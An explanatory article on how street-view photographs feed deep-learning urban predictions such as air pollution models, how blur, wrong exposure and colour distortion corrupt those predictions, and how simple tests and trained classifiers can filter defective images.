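# How blurred, badly exposed and colour-distorted street-view photographs degrade deep-learning predictions, and how to filter them

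## How street-view photographs become predictions

A street-view image is a ground-level photograph of a street with its coordinates attached. Mapping companies' cars take most of them, and volunteers take the rest. Researchers use these images to estimate things that nobody has measured at every address. *ZenSVI* (Ito, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a paper that introduces free software for such work, lists greenery, house prices, traffic flows, the state of the road surface, noise and people's sense of safety. Air pollution is another common target. It can change sharply within a few hundred metres, but monitoring stations stand far apart because they cost a lot, so researchers use existing photographs to estimate pollution between them.

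The usual method uses two models in sequence. A vision model, which is a neural network that takes an image and returns labels, scores or numbers, turns each photograph near a location into a list of numbers, and the researcher averages these lists over all the photographs. A regression model then learns how the averages relate to the quantity being predicted, using places where someone has measured it. The regression model can then estimate that quantity for any place that has photographs.

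### Where the photographs come from

Google launched Street View in 2007 with images of five American cities. By 2022 it had more than 220 billion images from about 100 countries and territories, according to Google's *Celebrating 15 years of Street View*. Filip Biljecki and Koichi Ito screened more than 600 papers for a review of the field. Most of the research relied on Google's images, according to the Urban Analytics Lab's *New paper* (2021), which announced the review.

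Google captures its images in a fairly uniform way. Cars carry cameras on their roofs, and people on foot carry a backpack version where cars cannot go. According to Google's *Discover when, where, and how we collect 360 imagery*, the company considers the weather when it decides where to drive, and software stitches overlapping pictures into one 360-degree panorama. Researchers rarely use the panorama itself. They request flat images from Google by specifying a location, compass heading, upward or downward tilt and field of view, so four requests at headings 90 degrees apart cover the whole horizon.

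Baidu launched its own street-view service in August 2013 in China, where Google did not offer one, according to The Next Web's *Baidu launches Total View, a Chinese version of Google Street View* (2013). Baidu also runs its own fleet, equipped with single-lens reflex cameras, GPS and inertial navigation (Bellingcat, *Baidu Maps*).

Anyone can upload photographs to Mapillary, taken with any camera. *Introducing Mapillary Global Street-level Imagery (beta)* (Shi and Windahl, 2026) puts its collection at more than 3 billion images. *Designing a User-centric Framework for Information Quality Ranking* (2024) points out that this openness makes image quality uneven. Some photographs, for example, may be taken on a phone through a dirty windscreen. Road coverage is also patchier than Google's, according to *Coverage and Bias of Street View Imagery in Mapping the Urban Environment* (2024).

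Google's images are probably the cleanest of these. In *Advancing Air Pollution Exposure Models with Open-Vocabulary Object Detection and Semantic Segmentation*, Yuan, Kerckhoffs and colleagues (2025) inspected two thousand randomly selected Google images from Amsterdam by eye and judged all of them to be of good quality. They add that Google typically filters out poor images before publication. Their check covered only one city, so it does not establish the quality of Google's images in other cities, let alone those of other providers.

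The number of photographs per street also varies, even within one service. *Artifacts of Idiosyncracy in Global Street View Data* (2025) found 12 to 14 Google images on suburban streets in some districts and only 4 or 5 on similar streets elsewhere. In an average of five photographs, each one has a fifth of the weight.

### From photographs to class shares

*Leveraging Street View and Remote Sensing Imagery to Enhance Air Quality Modeling*, a Virginia Tech dissertation (Qi, 2024), describes the procedure clearly. The test site was Blacksburg, a small town in Virginia, where cyclists had repeatedly ridden two routes of about 20 kilometres each with instruments that recorded black carbon (soot) and the number of particles in the air. Taking the median reading for each 100 metres of route gave 422 points with known pollution levels.

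Qi chose up to six street-view locations within 50 metres of each point and fetched four flat images at each location, 90 degrees apart, for up to 24 photographs per point. Surroundings further away also matter, since traffic on the next street pollutes too. So Qi laid a grid of 100-metre cells over everything within two kilometres, repeated the sampling in each cell, and grouped the results into eight circles, called buffers, with radii from 250 to 2,000 metres. This produced about 52,500 images for the whole town.

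Qi then used a vision model that performs semantic segmentation, assigning every pixel of an image to a class such as road, building or sky. Object detection, by contrast, finds and counts separate things, such as cars. The class share is the fraction of an image's pixels that the model assigns to one class. If it labels 200,000 of an image's 800,000 pixels as road, the road share is 0.25. Qi's model had 150 classes, so each photograph became 150 fractions that add up to one.

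In Blacksburg the average photograph was 28.1% sky, 25.8% road and 24.3% tree, but only 1.9% building and 0.8% car. The classes most directly tied to human activity can take up very little of the picture, so a modest number of wrongly labelled pixels can be large relative to their true share.

Wrong labels also occur in ordinary photographs. Only 57 of the 150 classes are commonly found outdoors, and Qi inspected the output and found pixels assigned to classes that did not belong there. Qi dealt with this partly by keeping only 31 classes with a plausible connection to air pollution before fitting the regression.

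Averaging over the four directions also helps correct the lopsided view of a place that any single direction gives. In *How to predict on-road air pollution based on street view images*, a study of Guangzhou, Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that views along the road are full of carriageway and vehicles, while views to the side hold more buildings, walls and fences.

### From class shares to a prediction

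The simplest regression model here is linear land-use regression, which predicts pollution at a point as a constant plus a weighted sum of variables describing the surroundings. Traditionally, these variables came from maps and registers, such as traffic counts, population density and the area of industrial land. Class shares can supplement or replace them. Programs often build the formula stepwise, starting with the variable that correlates best with the measurements, then repeatedly adding the one that best explains the remaining variation until further variables no longer help.

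A made-up case shows the arithmetic. Suppose a researcher has four photographs of one spot, and the vision model returns these shares (trees, cars and everything else make up the remainder):

| View | Road | Building | Sky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Behind | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| Left | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| Right | 0.12 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| **Average** | **0.25** | **0.29** | **0.22** |

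Suppose also that fitting to measured places elsewhere in the city has produced this formula for nitrogen dioxide, a gas that comes largely from traffic, in micrograms per cubic metre:

nitrogen dioxide = 20 + 40 × road + 10 × building − 15 × sky

With the averages, this gives 20 + 10 + 2.9 − 3.3 = 29.6. The view ahead alone would have given 32.5, and the view to the left 27.7. These two numbers differ only because the camera faced a different direction.

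Yuan and colleagues fitted a real formula of this kind for nitrogen dioxide in Amsterdam, with coefficients of 11.6 on the road share, 35.6 on the wall share and 11.2 on the grass share, alongside traffic, land-use and population terms. Grass does not emit nitrogen dioxide, but they explain that in street-view images it often lies in the median or on the verge of a major road, and that wall pixels often belong to tunnels. A class share is therefore useful as a sign of the kind of place photographed, and the formula holds only as long as the share keeps indicating the same kind of place.

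Many studies use a random forest instead of a linear formula. A random forest consists of a few hundred decision trees, each of which sorts locations by a chain of yes-or-no questions (is the road share above 0.3? is the sky share below 0.1?) and outputs a number. Each tree learns from a different random portion of the data, and the forest's prediction is the average over the trees. Unlike a weighted sum, a random forest can capture thresholds and effects that depend on combinations of features.

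Researchers evaluate these models by comparing predictions with measurements. Mean absolute error is the average size of the errors, ignoring their direction. Mean squared error is the average of the squared errors, so it gives more weight to large ones. For example, errors of 1, 1 and 4 have the same mean absolute error as errors of 2, 2 and 2, but their mean squared error is 6 instead of 4. R² is the fraction of the variation between places that the predictions account for, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting the mean everywhere.

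A model with many inputs can score a high R² by memorising its data. Cross-validation guards against this. In the ten-fold version, the researcher splits the data into ten parts, fits the model on nine, predicts the tenth, and repeats this until every part has been predicted. The R² of those predictions is the cross-validated R². In Blacksburg, with all 150 classes available, the model for black carbon reached an R² of 0.77 on the data it was fitted to (after the standard adjustment for the number of inputs), but only 0.42 in cross-validation. Using only the 31 pollution-related classes lowered the first figure to 0.63 but raised the cross-validated R² to 0.57.

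Different measures can also rank models differently. At 33 fixed monitoring sites in Amsterdam, Yuan and colleagues' random forest had an R² of 0.60 and a mean absolute error of 5.38, while their linear model had an R² of 0.27 but a smaller error of 4.10. They calculated R² as the squared correlation, which can be high when a model gets the ranking and spread of places right, even if every prediction is too high. Any reported percentage improvement in accuracy from cleaning up the photographs therefore depends on the measure used.

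Qi also built a national random forest model of nitrogen dioxide in the United States from 336,544 images taken near official monitors. It reached a cross-validated R² of 0.88 with street-view features alone. This high score is somewhat inflated because the folds divided yearly records at random, so the same monitor could appear in the training data for one year and the test data for another. In Amsterdam, where the models already had good traffic data, adding street-view features raised R² by only 0.01 to 0.05, which suggests that photographs help most where other data are poor.

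### Scoring the photograph directly

Some researchers skip the class shares and train one network to predict the outcome directly from the pixels. Suel, Sorek-Hamer and colleagues (2022), in *What you see is what you breathe?*, trained networks on street images from London, New York and Vancouver to predict nitrogen dioxide and fine particles. Their training targets were estimates from older pollution models, so the networks could at best learn to reproduce those estimates.

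A newer variant uses a vision-language model, which takes an image and a written question and answers in words or numbers. *From Street View Imagery to Street Quality Indicators* (2026) describes one that rates street quality from photographs using only prompts, with no training for the task. Results depend heavily on the question. Tan (2026), in *Seeing the City or Recognizing the Place?*, put seven questions about places to three small vision-language models. Predictions from photographs beat those from nearby records for building type, building function and the floor count of low buildings. For road damage, the models' balanced accuracy was 50.4% to 54.7%, little better than the 50% from always answering "no damage". Looking up the labels of neighbouring stretches of road gave 72.3%. Road damage is visible in a photograph, so the failure is surely due in part to the models.

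In *Perceiving exposure segregation with open urban imagery*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) used both kinds of method to predict how little people of different incomes mix in daily life in 10,030 American communities. A multimodal model that they adapted to the task did best, with a correlation of 0.77 between prediction and measurement, ahead of regressions on averaged class shares. However, the model also used satellite images, which the regressions did not, so the comparison is not quite like for like.

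Direct scoring is still affected by the quirks of individual photographs. *You Cannot Photograph the Same Street Twice* (2026) compared repeated Google captures of unchanged streets in five American cities. Re-photographing a street changed the score a vision-language model gave it by two-thirds of the average difference between two streets in the same city. Averaging is the usual remedy here too. *Cross-View Urban Sensing* (2026), for example, cuts each panorama into four views, scores each for qualities such as safety and greenness, and averages the scores.

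But averaging only reduces errors that tend to cancel, and it gives every photograph full weight. For a blurred, badly exposed or tinted photograph, the segmentation model still produces class shares that add up to one, and these look like any others in the table used for the regression. What happens to the prediction when some of the photographs are defective, and how much accuracy can a researcher recover by finding them first?

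## What blur, wrong exposure and colour distortion do to a photograph

A digital photograph is a grid of pixels, each storing three whole numbers from 0 to 255 for red, green and blue light. Black is 0, 0, 0 and white is 255, 255, 255. Zhong and colleagues searched their Guangzhou photographs for four defects: blur, overexposure, underexposure and colour-channel distortion. All four are image corruptions, because they change the numbers while the street stays the same. A program can recover the original numbers after a mild colour shift, but not after severe overexposure.

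Hou and Biljecki (2022), in *A comprehensive framework for evaluating the quality of street view imagery*, listed 48 quality elements in seven categories after reviewing earlier research and data standards and looking through tens of thousands of images. Most of the elements concern matters such as the accuracy of the recorded position or how much of a city the images cover. Only eight concern the picture itself: image size, blurriness, obstruction, illumination, noise, capture settings, distortion and stitching errors. Illumination includes overexposure, underexposure and the false colour that a tinted window produces.

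The framework sets no minimum quality scores, because whether an image is usable depends on the purpose. Hou and Biljecki note that they could only see images that had passed the services' own quality checks, so they may have missed some kinds of fault.

### Blur

Blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it. If I is the sharp image and K is a small grid of weights, called the kernel, the blurred image is

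I′(x, y) = Σ I(x − i, y − j) × K(i, j)

where the sum runs over all positions (i, j) in the kernel. The weights add up to 1, so the picture as a whole gets neither brighter nor darker. The shape of the kernel depends on what went wrong.

Motion blur happens when the camera moves while the shutter is open, so that light from one point lands on a whole line of pixels. For a horizontal movement of k pixels, the kernel is a row of k weights, each equal to 1/k. Suppose a row of pixels crosses a dark pole, one pixel wide, in front of a bright wall:

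200, 200, 50, 200, 200

With k = 3 this becomes

200, 150, 150, 150, 200

The pole was 150 units darker than the wall. It is now three pixels wide and only 50 units darker. With k = 15 the difference would be 10 units, which is hard to see. *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Mammen, Mammen and colleagues, 2026) simulated motion blur on driving photographs with kernels of 15 to 34 pixels, so a thin pole would be nearly invisible in its images.

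The effect of motion blur also depends on its direction. Horizontal motion smears poles and the vertical corners of buildings, but it hardly affects a kerb that runs horizontally across the picture, because averaging along an edge mixes pixels that were already similar.

A car travelling at 36 kilometres an hour moves 10 centimetres in a hundredth of a second. In a sideways view 640 pixels wide, with a 90-degree field of view, a façade ten metres away takes up 32 pixels per metre, so an exposure of that length would smear it across about 3 pixels. A lamp post only 2.5 metres away would smear across about 13. The façade would smear that much too if dim light forced the camera to keep its shutter open four times as long. *Small Obstacle Avoidance Based on RGB-D Semantic Segmentation* (2019), a paper on robot navigation, also notes that motion blur is worse in poor light. In the view straight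 ahead, the car's movement spreads points outwards from the centre of the picture. *Visual Robustness Benchmark for Visual Question Answering (VQA)* (2024) treats this effect, called zoom blur, as a separate type.

Focus blur happens when the lens is set for the wrong distance. Its kernel is a disc, so it softens edges in every direction. Hou and Biljecki describe a typical cause in street photography, where a camera mounted inside a car focuses on the windscreen instead of the street. The amount of blur depends on how far an object lies from the distance in focus, so one picture can contain both sharp and blurred objects. *On the Design of Privacy-Aware Cameras* (2022) simulates a camera that deliberately uses focus blur to make number plates unreadable while leaving urban scenes clear enough for semantic segmentation. The letters on a plate disappear first because they are much finer than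 a road or a building.

Even a correctly focused lens blurs the image slightly, and *Benchmarking the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models* (2019) notes that this blur is typically stronger at the edge than in the centre.

Large shapes remain visible after blurring. A road 300 pixels wide is still there after a 15-pixel blur, only with soft borders. For smaller details, a program that knows or can estimate the kernel can partly reverse the averaging, a process called deconvolution, but some patterns cannot be recovered. Take a railing of alternating light and dark pixels with values 200, 50, 200, 50. Averaging each pixel with one neighbour turns every value into 125, so no calculation on the blurred values can distinguish the railing from a plain grey wall with a value of 125.

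### Overexposure and underexposure

Exposure is the amount of light that reaches the camera's sensor. In a simple model, changing it multiplies every pixel by a factor g, after which the camera rounds the result and replaces anything above 255 with 255:

I′ = min(255, round(g × I))

Real cameras also apply a curve before saving the numbers, but the ceiling works the same way. The table shows what happens to four surfaces, each given a single brightness value for simplicity.

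| Surface | Well exposed | Twice the light | A hundredth of the light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sky | 240 | 255 | 2 |
| Pale façade | 180 | 255 | 2 |
| Road | 130 | 255 | 1 |
| Tree | 60 | 120 | 1 |

With twice the light, the sky, the façade and the road are all clipped to the maximum value of 255, so the borders between them disappear. Halving the values afterwards restores the tree from 120 to 60, but the other three surfaces remain a single patch, now grey instead of white.

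With a hundredth of the light, rounding does similar damage at the dark end of the range, giving the sky and the façade one value and the road and the tree another. Real photographs taken in so little light are even worse, because sensors add random noise that hides a difference of one unit. *Semantic Misalignment in Vision-Language Models under Perceptual Degradation* (2026) therefore simulates low light by darkening the image and then adding noise.

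Moderate underexposure does much less damage than moderate overexposure. With a quarter of the light, the four surfaces come out at 60, 45, 33 and 15. These values are still distinct, and multiplying them by four nearly restores the originals. With four times the light, every surface except the tree would clip, and the tree would be at 240, close to the limit.

Low sun is a common cause of wrong exposure in street photography. According to Hou and Biljecki, pointing a camera towards the light source can cause overexposure or underexposure, sometimes with glare and reflections. Mammen and colleagues simulate glare by adding a round bright spot to the image and then clipping values at 255. The spot adds at least 255 at its centre, so every surface there turns pure white. One radius from the centre (150 to 300 pixels in their set-up), it still adds about 155 or more, so any surface with a value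 above 100 also clips.

Simulated glare makes images brighter, but *You Cannot Photograph the Same Street Twice* found that photographs people had labelled as showing glare were darker and had less contrast than photographs taken in clear weather. This is probably because cameras reduce their exposure when they face the sun, which leaves the street too dark. A single photograph can then be overexposed in the sky and underexposed everywhere else. A tunnel can have the same effect, with dark walls around a white exit. Tests with artificial glare may therefore be a poor guide to photographs taken against a low sun.

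### Colour-channel distortion

Colour-channel distortion changes red, green and blue by different amounts. For red the formula is

R′ = a × R + b

and green and blue have their own values of a and b. Suppose a tinted car window lets through 80% of the red light, 90% of the green and all of the blue. A grey road of 130, 130, 130 becomes 104, 117, 130, which looks bluish. A green leaf of 60, 120, 50 becomes 48, 108, 50. Tinted glass is one cause that Hou and Biljecki give, and they also mention filters that people apply when taking or editing a photograph. Another is a wrong white balance, the adjustment by which a camera compensates for the colour of the light.

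If the factors are known, dividing by them restores the original colours, apart from small rounding errors. Something in the picture that should be white or grey, such as a lane marking, can be used to estimate them. Even without correction, the road still differs in colour from the leaf, and the border between them stays in the same place.

Colour distortion can't be fully reversed once a channel reaches the end of its range. If the distortion multiplies red by 1.5, a red value of 200 becomes 300, which the camera stores as 255. Dividing by 1.5 then gives 170, as it does for every surface whose red value was 170 or higher. A very strong tint can also shrink one channel to almost nothing. Severe colour distortion therefore destroys information in individual channels in the same way as overexposure.

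The defects thus differ in how many scenes could have produced the same damaged picture. A mildly tinted picture could have come from only one scene, apart from some rounding, while a clipped one could have come from very many. Zhong and colleagues' example images fit this pattern. The overexposed, underexposed and blurred photographs were nearly unrecognisable, but the vision model's class shares were still fairly accurate for the colour-distorted ones.

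But that tolerance depends on the method. Some researchers measure greenery by counting pixels whose colour falls within a fixed range of greens. A tint can push leaves out of that range, but a segmentation model may still recognise them as trees because it also uses shape and texture.

### Good photographs that mislead

A photograph can be technically perfect and still give the wrong idea of a street. If an ideal camera at the same spot and moment would have taken the same picture, the photograph is not defective, whatever the street looked like that day.

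Winter trees are the clearest case. For *Quantifying seasonal bias in street view imagery for urban form assessment* (2025), Zhao, Liang and colleagues collected 262,988 Google images from 65,747 locations in 40 cities, with one image per season for each location. The four images for each location were taken within about 19 metres and five years of each other, which limits the effect of new construction. A segmentation model measured the green view index, the share of each image classified as vegetation. The average difference between seasons was 54%.

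This figure is called the "mean absolute percentage error", but it measures differences between seasons, none of which Zhao and colleagues treat as the correct one. It also overstates the typical change. The calculation divides each difference by the share in one of the seasons, so a street that goes from 2% vegetation to 4% counts as a 100% difference. In Montreal the mean difference was 90%, but the median was 50%. For buildings, whose share is often close to zero, the mean was 857%. The average absolute difference in the green view index is easier to interpret. It was 0.071, or about seven percentage points of the picture.

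Season does not explain all of the difference in greenery either. Singapore has almost no seasons, yet it had the largest absolute difference of all the cities. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to its abundant vegetation, but some of the difference must come from other things that vary between two photographs of the same place, such as traffic and the exact camera position.

Season still has a clear effect in cities with cold winters. In Toronto, the median green view index fell from 0.179 in summer to 0.150 in winter, while the building share rose from 0.045 to 0.066 because bare trees hide less. Snow covered the grass in one suburban scene, and on a residential street the bare trees were hard to tell apart from the houses behind them. In a park, however, the model could recognise the leafless trees because their outlines were clear.

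How much this matters again depends on the method. In one example, the segmentation model gave 0.245 in summer and 0.232 in winter, but counting green pixels gave 0.237 and 0.046.

Weather has a similar effect. *Does weather matter?* (Ki and colleagues, 2026) compared repeated Google images using models that predict how people perceive a street, such as how safe it looks. According to *You Cannot Photograph the Same Street Twice*, the study found that the weather at the moment of capture shifts the predicted scores, by different amounts in different cities. The second paper also describes a street in Oakland where nothing was built or removed between June 2021 and January 2023, but by the second date the trees had lost their leaves and the sky was overcast. The perception scores differed by 1.08 points out of ten, about 90% of the average difference between two places in the same city.

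A photograph taken in the rain or the dark can still be a good one. For *How Do Weather and Time of Day Affect Street Impression?*, Harada and Oki (2025) photographed streets in four districts of Tokyo's Setagaya ward from a bicycle, in different weather and at different times of day, and asked people to rate them. Their model identified streets that tended to score higher at night or in the rain. Discarding the photographs taken in those conditions would remove the evidence of this difference.

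Rain and night do make defects more likely, though. Drops on the lens blur the picture, and darkness requires a longer exposure, which increases motion blur. A rainy photograph can therefore show both a wet road that is part of the scene and a smear caused by water on the lens.

A passing lorry causes a different problem by blocking the view. Hou and Biljecki show two Mapillary photographs taken at the same location, one with a vehicle in front of the roadside greenery. Even if a vision model labels every pixel of that photograph correctly, the vegetation share will be too low for the street. The same photograph is fine for counting vehicles. Zhong and colleagues mention obstruction by vehicles as a problem, but it is not among the four defects they tested for.

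The blurring of faces and number plates is deliberate and usually covers a small part of the picture. Hou and Biljecki's framework classes it as a privacy measure and treats its absence as a fault. It counts as a blur defect only when it covers more than it needs to.

Adversarial changes are also deliberate, but they are meant to fool a model. Someone calculates a pattern of tiny changes, perhaps one or two units per pixel, that makes a particular model give a wrong answer while the photograph looks normal to a person. The four defects arise by accident and are usually visible. A model's output can also change without an attacker or a visible defect. In *You Cannot Photograph the Same Street Twice*, saving the same image at JPEG quality 88 instead of 92, a difference people cannot see, shifted perception scores by 43% of the average difference between places.

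Fog is the hardest case to distinguish from a defect using pixel values alone. Mammen and colleagues simulate it by blending the image with white. If the blend is 60% white, a tree's pixel value rises from 60 to 177 and a road's from 130 to 205. The difference between them shrinks from 70 to 28 but does not disappear as it does with clipping. Fog can still resemble overexposure statistically. *You Cannot Photograph the Same Street Twice* reports that in a set of 4,000 hand-labelled photographs, the foggy ones had eight times as many nearly saturated pixels as those taken in clear weather. The ZenSVI software from Ito and colleagues labels quality, weather, lighting, glare and reflection separately, so a researcher can remove a blurred photograph and keep a foggy one.

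## How a program recognises a bad photograph

A program can use simple arithmetic on pixel values to test for all four defects that Zhong and colleagues looked for. The tests need no training data and are fast enough for millions of photographs. But each test measures something that usually accompanies the defect, such as a lack of sharp edges, and some good photographs have that too.

### Testing for blur

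Brightness changes abruptly at the edges in a sharp photograph and gradually in a blurred one. To measure this, the program first turns the colour picture into a grey one, typically as 0.299 × red + 0.587 × green + 0.114 × blue. It then calculates the Laplacian at every pixel, which is the sum of the four neighbouring pixels minus four times the pixel itself:

L(x, y) = I(x − 1, y) + I(x + 1, y) + I(x, y − 1) + I(x, y + 1) − 4 × I(x, y)

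This operation works like blurring, but its kernel has −4 in the centre, 1 on each of the four sides and 0 in the corners. The result is 0 where brightness is uniform and large on a thin dark line. The program then calculates the variance of all the results, which is their average squared distance from their mean. A low variance means few abrupt changes in brightness, so the program classifies the photograph as blurred.

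The earlier dark pole in front of a bright wall can also be shown as a patch of five by five pixels. Every row of the patch is the same, so one row describes it. The kernel can be centred only on the inner three by three pixels, which gives three results per row.

| Patch | Each row | Laplacian in each row | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 200, 200, 50, 200, 200 | −150, 300, −150 | 45,000 |
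| Blurred over three pixels | 200, 150, 150, 150, 200 | 50, 0, 50 | 556 |

The blur has cut the variance by a factor of 81. The program would sort these patches correctly with any threshold between the two values.

A blank wall causes the most obvious error. Every pixel has the same value, so the variance is 0, lower than that of the blurred pole. Open sky is nearly as uniform, so a sharp photograph that is mostly sky and smooth asphalt can fail the test.

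Darkness also lowers the variance. If the camera had received a tenth of the light, each row of the sharp patch would be 20, 20, 5, 20, 20 and the variance would be 450. The sharp but dark pole would then be rated more blurred than the smeared one. Independent random sensor noise with a standard deviation of σ adds 20σ² to the variance, so noise of only 5 units gives a blank wall a variance of 500. A grainy photograph may therefore pass as sharp even if the camera moved.

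The direction of movement also matters, because horizontal motion leaves horizontal edges sharp. If the pole is turned on its side, the variance is still 45,000 after the same blur. A photograph with strong horizontal lines can therefore pass even if every upright object in it is blurred beyond recognition.

### Testing for wrong exposure

To check exposure, the program converts each pixel from red, green and blue to hue, saturation and value, then uses only the last two. Value is the largest of the red, green and blue channels, and saturation is the difference between the largest and the smallest, divided by the largest. White has a high value and almost no saturation. A bright red sign with the channels 255, 40, 40 also has a value of 255, but its saturation is 0.84, so the program does not count it as white.

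The program then counts the nearly white and nearly black pixels. It might treat a pixel as nearly white if its brightness value is at least 250 and its saturation at most 0.1, and as nearly black if its brightness value is at most 30. It marks a photograph as overexposed if more than half of the pixels are nearly white, and as underexposed if more than half are nearly black.

A photograph might be 30% sky, 20% pale façade, 30% road and 20% tree, all roughly grey, with brightness values of 240, 180, 130 and 60. With 1.2 times the light, only the sky becomes nearly white, so 30% of the photograph is nearly white and it passes. With 1.5 times the light, the façade also becomes nearly white and the total is exactly 50%. With twice the light, the road does too and the total is 80%. With a quarter of the original light, only the tree becomes nearly black. The photograph passes, which is reasonable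 because brightening it would restore most of the detail.

A program can reject a correctly exposed photograph because the scene itself is very bright or very dark. Sky and road together made up 54% of the average photograph in Qi's Blacksburg images. When the sky is cloudy and snow covers the road, both can come out nearly white, and the program rejects the photograph. It can also reject a night photograph for being mostly black, even when the camera has recorded everything a person standing there would see.

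The program accepts some badly exposed photographs. A camera facing a low sun may produce a picture that is 45% white sky and 45% black street. Neither share exceeds half, so the picture passes even though only a tenth of it has any detail left. Adding the two shares would catch this. The program will also miss a clipped photograph that someone has darkened before uploading, because the empty white areas are now grey.

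### Testing for a colour cast

A histogram counts how many pixels have each brightness value from 0 to 255. The program makes one for each of the three colour channels and compares them. Streets contain a lot of grey, which has equal red, green and blue values, so the three histograms usually overlap. A tint shifts one of them left or right.

The simplest comparison uses the channel averages. The table shows three imaginary photographs. The first is 60% grey road, 20% white sky and 20% leaves. The second shows the same street through the tinted car window described earlier, which dims red most and does not dim blue. The third is 60% red brick (160, 80, 60), 20% grey road and 20% white sky, in its true colours.

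| Photograph | Red | Green | Blue | Red ÷ blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey street | 138 | 150 | 136 | 1.01 |
| Grey street through tinted glass | 110 | 135 | 136 | 0.81 |
| Brick street | 170 | 122 | 110 | 1.55 |

The brick street is further from colour balance than the tinted one, so any threshold on this ratio that rejects the tinted photograph also rejects the brick one. Comparing full histograms instead of averages doesn't solve the problem, because the brick shifts them too.

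One way to tell a colour cast from the scene's own colours is to check only something that should be grey, such as the road. In the brick street the road is still a neutral grey, whereas behind the tinted glass it looks bluish. The program needs to know which pixels are road, but Zhong and colleagues' examples suggest that a segmentation model can identify them even when the colours are distorted. The check can also mistake evening light for a colour fault, because low sun turns a grey road orange.

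### Choosing a threshold

All three tests produce a number, and someone has to choose the threshold that separates good photographs from bad ones. Hou and Biljecki applied the Laplacian test to Mapillary images from Kowloon, a densely built part of Hong Kong, and set the threshold by trial. Kowloon's streets are probably full of windows, signs and railings, which give a high variance when they are in focus. The same threshold would be too strict for a road through open fields.

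A different camera can cause the same problem. Suppose the pixel values at a sharp border go straight from 200 to 50. Enlarging the photograph to twice its width puts a pixel of 125 between them, and the largest Laplacian at the border falls from 150 to 75. The variance is much lower, although the scene and the lens are the same. A researcher should therefore resize all photographs to the same dimensions before testing them. Cameras also differ in how much they sharpen a picture before saving it, and resizing does not remove that difference.

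The safest way to set a threshold is to label some photographs from the same city and source by hand. Suppose a researcher labels 1,000 photographs, 50 of them blurred, and a threshold flags 45 of the blurred ones and 95 of the 950 sharp ones. Its recall, the share of blurred photographs that it flags, is 90%. Its precision, the share of flagged photographs that are blurred, is only 32% (45 of 140), even though it flags only a tenth of the sharp ones.

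Accuracy, the share of all photographs that the program sorts correctly, does not reveal this. Here it is 90%, but a program that never flagged anything would score 95%. When defects are rare, accuracy is a poor measure of a detector's usefulness, and this also applies to detectors that learn from examples.

### Detectors that learn from examples

A neural network can learn to judge the quality of photographs from human labels instead of applying a fixed formula. In principle it can tell a blank wall from a blurred one, because it was trained on examples of both.

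Mapillary's *Introducing the Quality Score* (2020) describes one of the first systems for rating the quality of street-view images. Neural networks estimated seven properties of each photograph: blur, occlusion (such as by the car or water drops), windscreen reflections, bad illumination, bad weather, night-time capture and bad capture settings such as a close-up. The company combined these with fixed properties such as resolution into a weighted score from 1 to 5, which users could filter by.

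The list omits colour distortion but includes fog, rain and night, which are conditions of the scene. A sharp photograph of a street at night could therefore get the same score as a slightly blurred one taken at noon, and a researcher who saw only the total score could not tell them apart. Mapillary acknowledged that quality depends on the use, since a person exploring a city wants attractive images while a company mapping benches wants images in which its software can find them.

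Hou and Biljecki report that the scores had disappeared from the website by 2022, and they found little public information about how the scores had worked. KartaView, another service for volunteers' photographs, also seems to have an internal score, but they found no documentation for it.

Hou, Quintana and colleagues (2024) provided an open alternative in *Global Streetscapes*. They collected 10 million Mapillary and KartaView images from 688 cities, had two trained annotators label more than 10,000 of them, and trained a separate classifier for each of eight properties. One property was quality, which the annotators labelled as good, slightly poor or very poor. Good images were clear, with little blocking the view. Slightly poor images showed the overall scene but not the finer details, for example because of slight blur or raindrops on the windscreen. Very poor images were heavily blurred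 or very badly lit. Night photographs did not count as poor if they were acceptably clear.

The two annotators agreed on quality for 84.8% of the 1,600 images that both of them labelled, so even people differ over roughly one image in seven. To test the classifiers, Hou and colleagues used cities that were absent from the training data. The results for five of the properties were:

| Property | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
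|---|---|---|
| Lighting (day, night, dusk or dawn) | 96.2% | 0.905 |
| Glare | 94.1% | 0.631 |
| Quality | 79.9% | 0.410 |
| Windscreen reflection | 78.7% | 0.757 |
| Weather | 75.5% | 0.599 |

F1 combines precision and recall into a number between 0 and 1 that is high only if both are high. Macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for each label, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. The quality classifier has the lowest macro F1 of all eight, despite an accuracy close to 80%. Hou and colleagues attribute such gaps largely to labels with few examples. For quality, those are presumably the labels for poor photographs, which are the ones a researcher wants to find.

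They also report that the classifier misjudges more good images than poor ones, and suggest that filtering with it would leave mostly good images. That is probably true, but if most of the images were good to begin with, a much worse filter would also leave mostly good ones. Many of the images the classifier rejects are good.

Few researchers have such a filter readily available. Ito and colleagues compared 13 software packages for street-view images, including their own ZenSVI, and found that only four offered any quality assessment.

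*Street view images blur detection* (Moeini, Yaghoubi and Frintrop, 2024) reports a far higher figure for blur alone. Its system, SBDNet, first classifies a Google street-view image as blurred or clear. A second part of the network then marks the affected regions in blurred images only, which saves time on clear ones. After training on 2,000 images, SBDNet correctly classified 96% of 1,000 test images and found 95% of the blurred ones.

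But Moeini and colleagues made the blurred images themselves, by applying a blur filter inside boxes on clear photographs. They placed the boxes around cars if their software found any, and at random otherwise. The result looks more like a deliberately blurred number plate than a photograph from a moving car. Sharp pixels also meet blurred ones abruptly at the border of each box, and a network could learn to detect that border. Moeini and colleagues say that their images do not represent motion blur. About half of their test images were blurred, a much higher proportion than a researcher would expect in Google's images, so the precision of 97% would fall in practice.

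They also used real photographs to train and test the part that marks blurred regions, but these were mostly out of focus and not specifically of streets. On one standard collection, its average error per pixel was 0.146, against 0.041 for the best of six competing methods, though the two scored almost the same on how well the marked regions matched the true ones. There is no equivalent test on real blurred street-view images.

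### Quality for people and quality for models

A more basic limitation of human labels is that they record whether a photograph looks good to a person, while the regression depends on a vision model's output. *You Cannot Photograph the Same Street Twice* found that an invisible change in JPEG compression considerably altered a model's scores. A photograph that looks terrible can also still be usable. *Designing a User-centric Framework for Information Quality Ranking* shows a blurry dashboard-camera picture that is too poor for counting cars or measuring pavement width but clear enough for estimating how much sky is visible.

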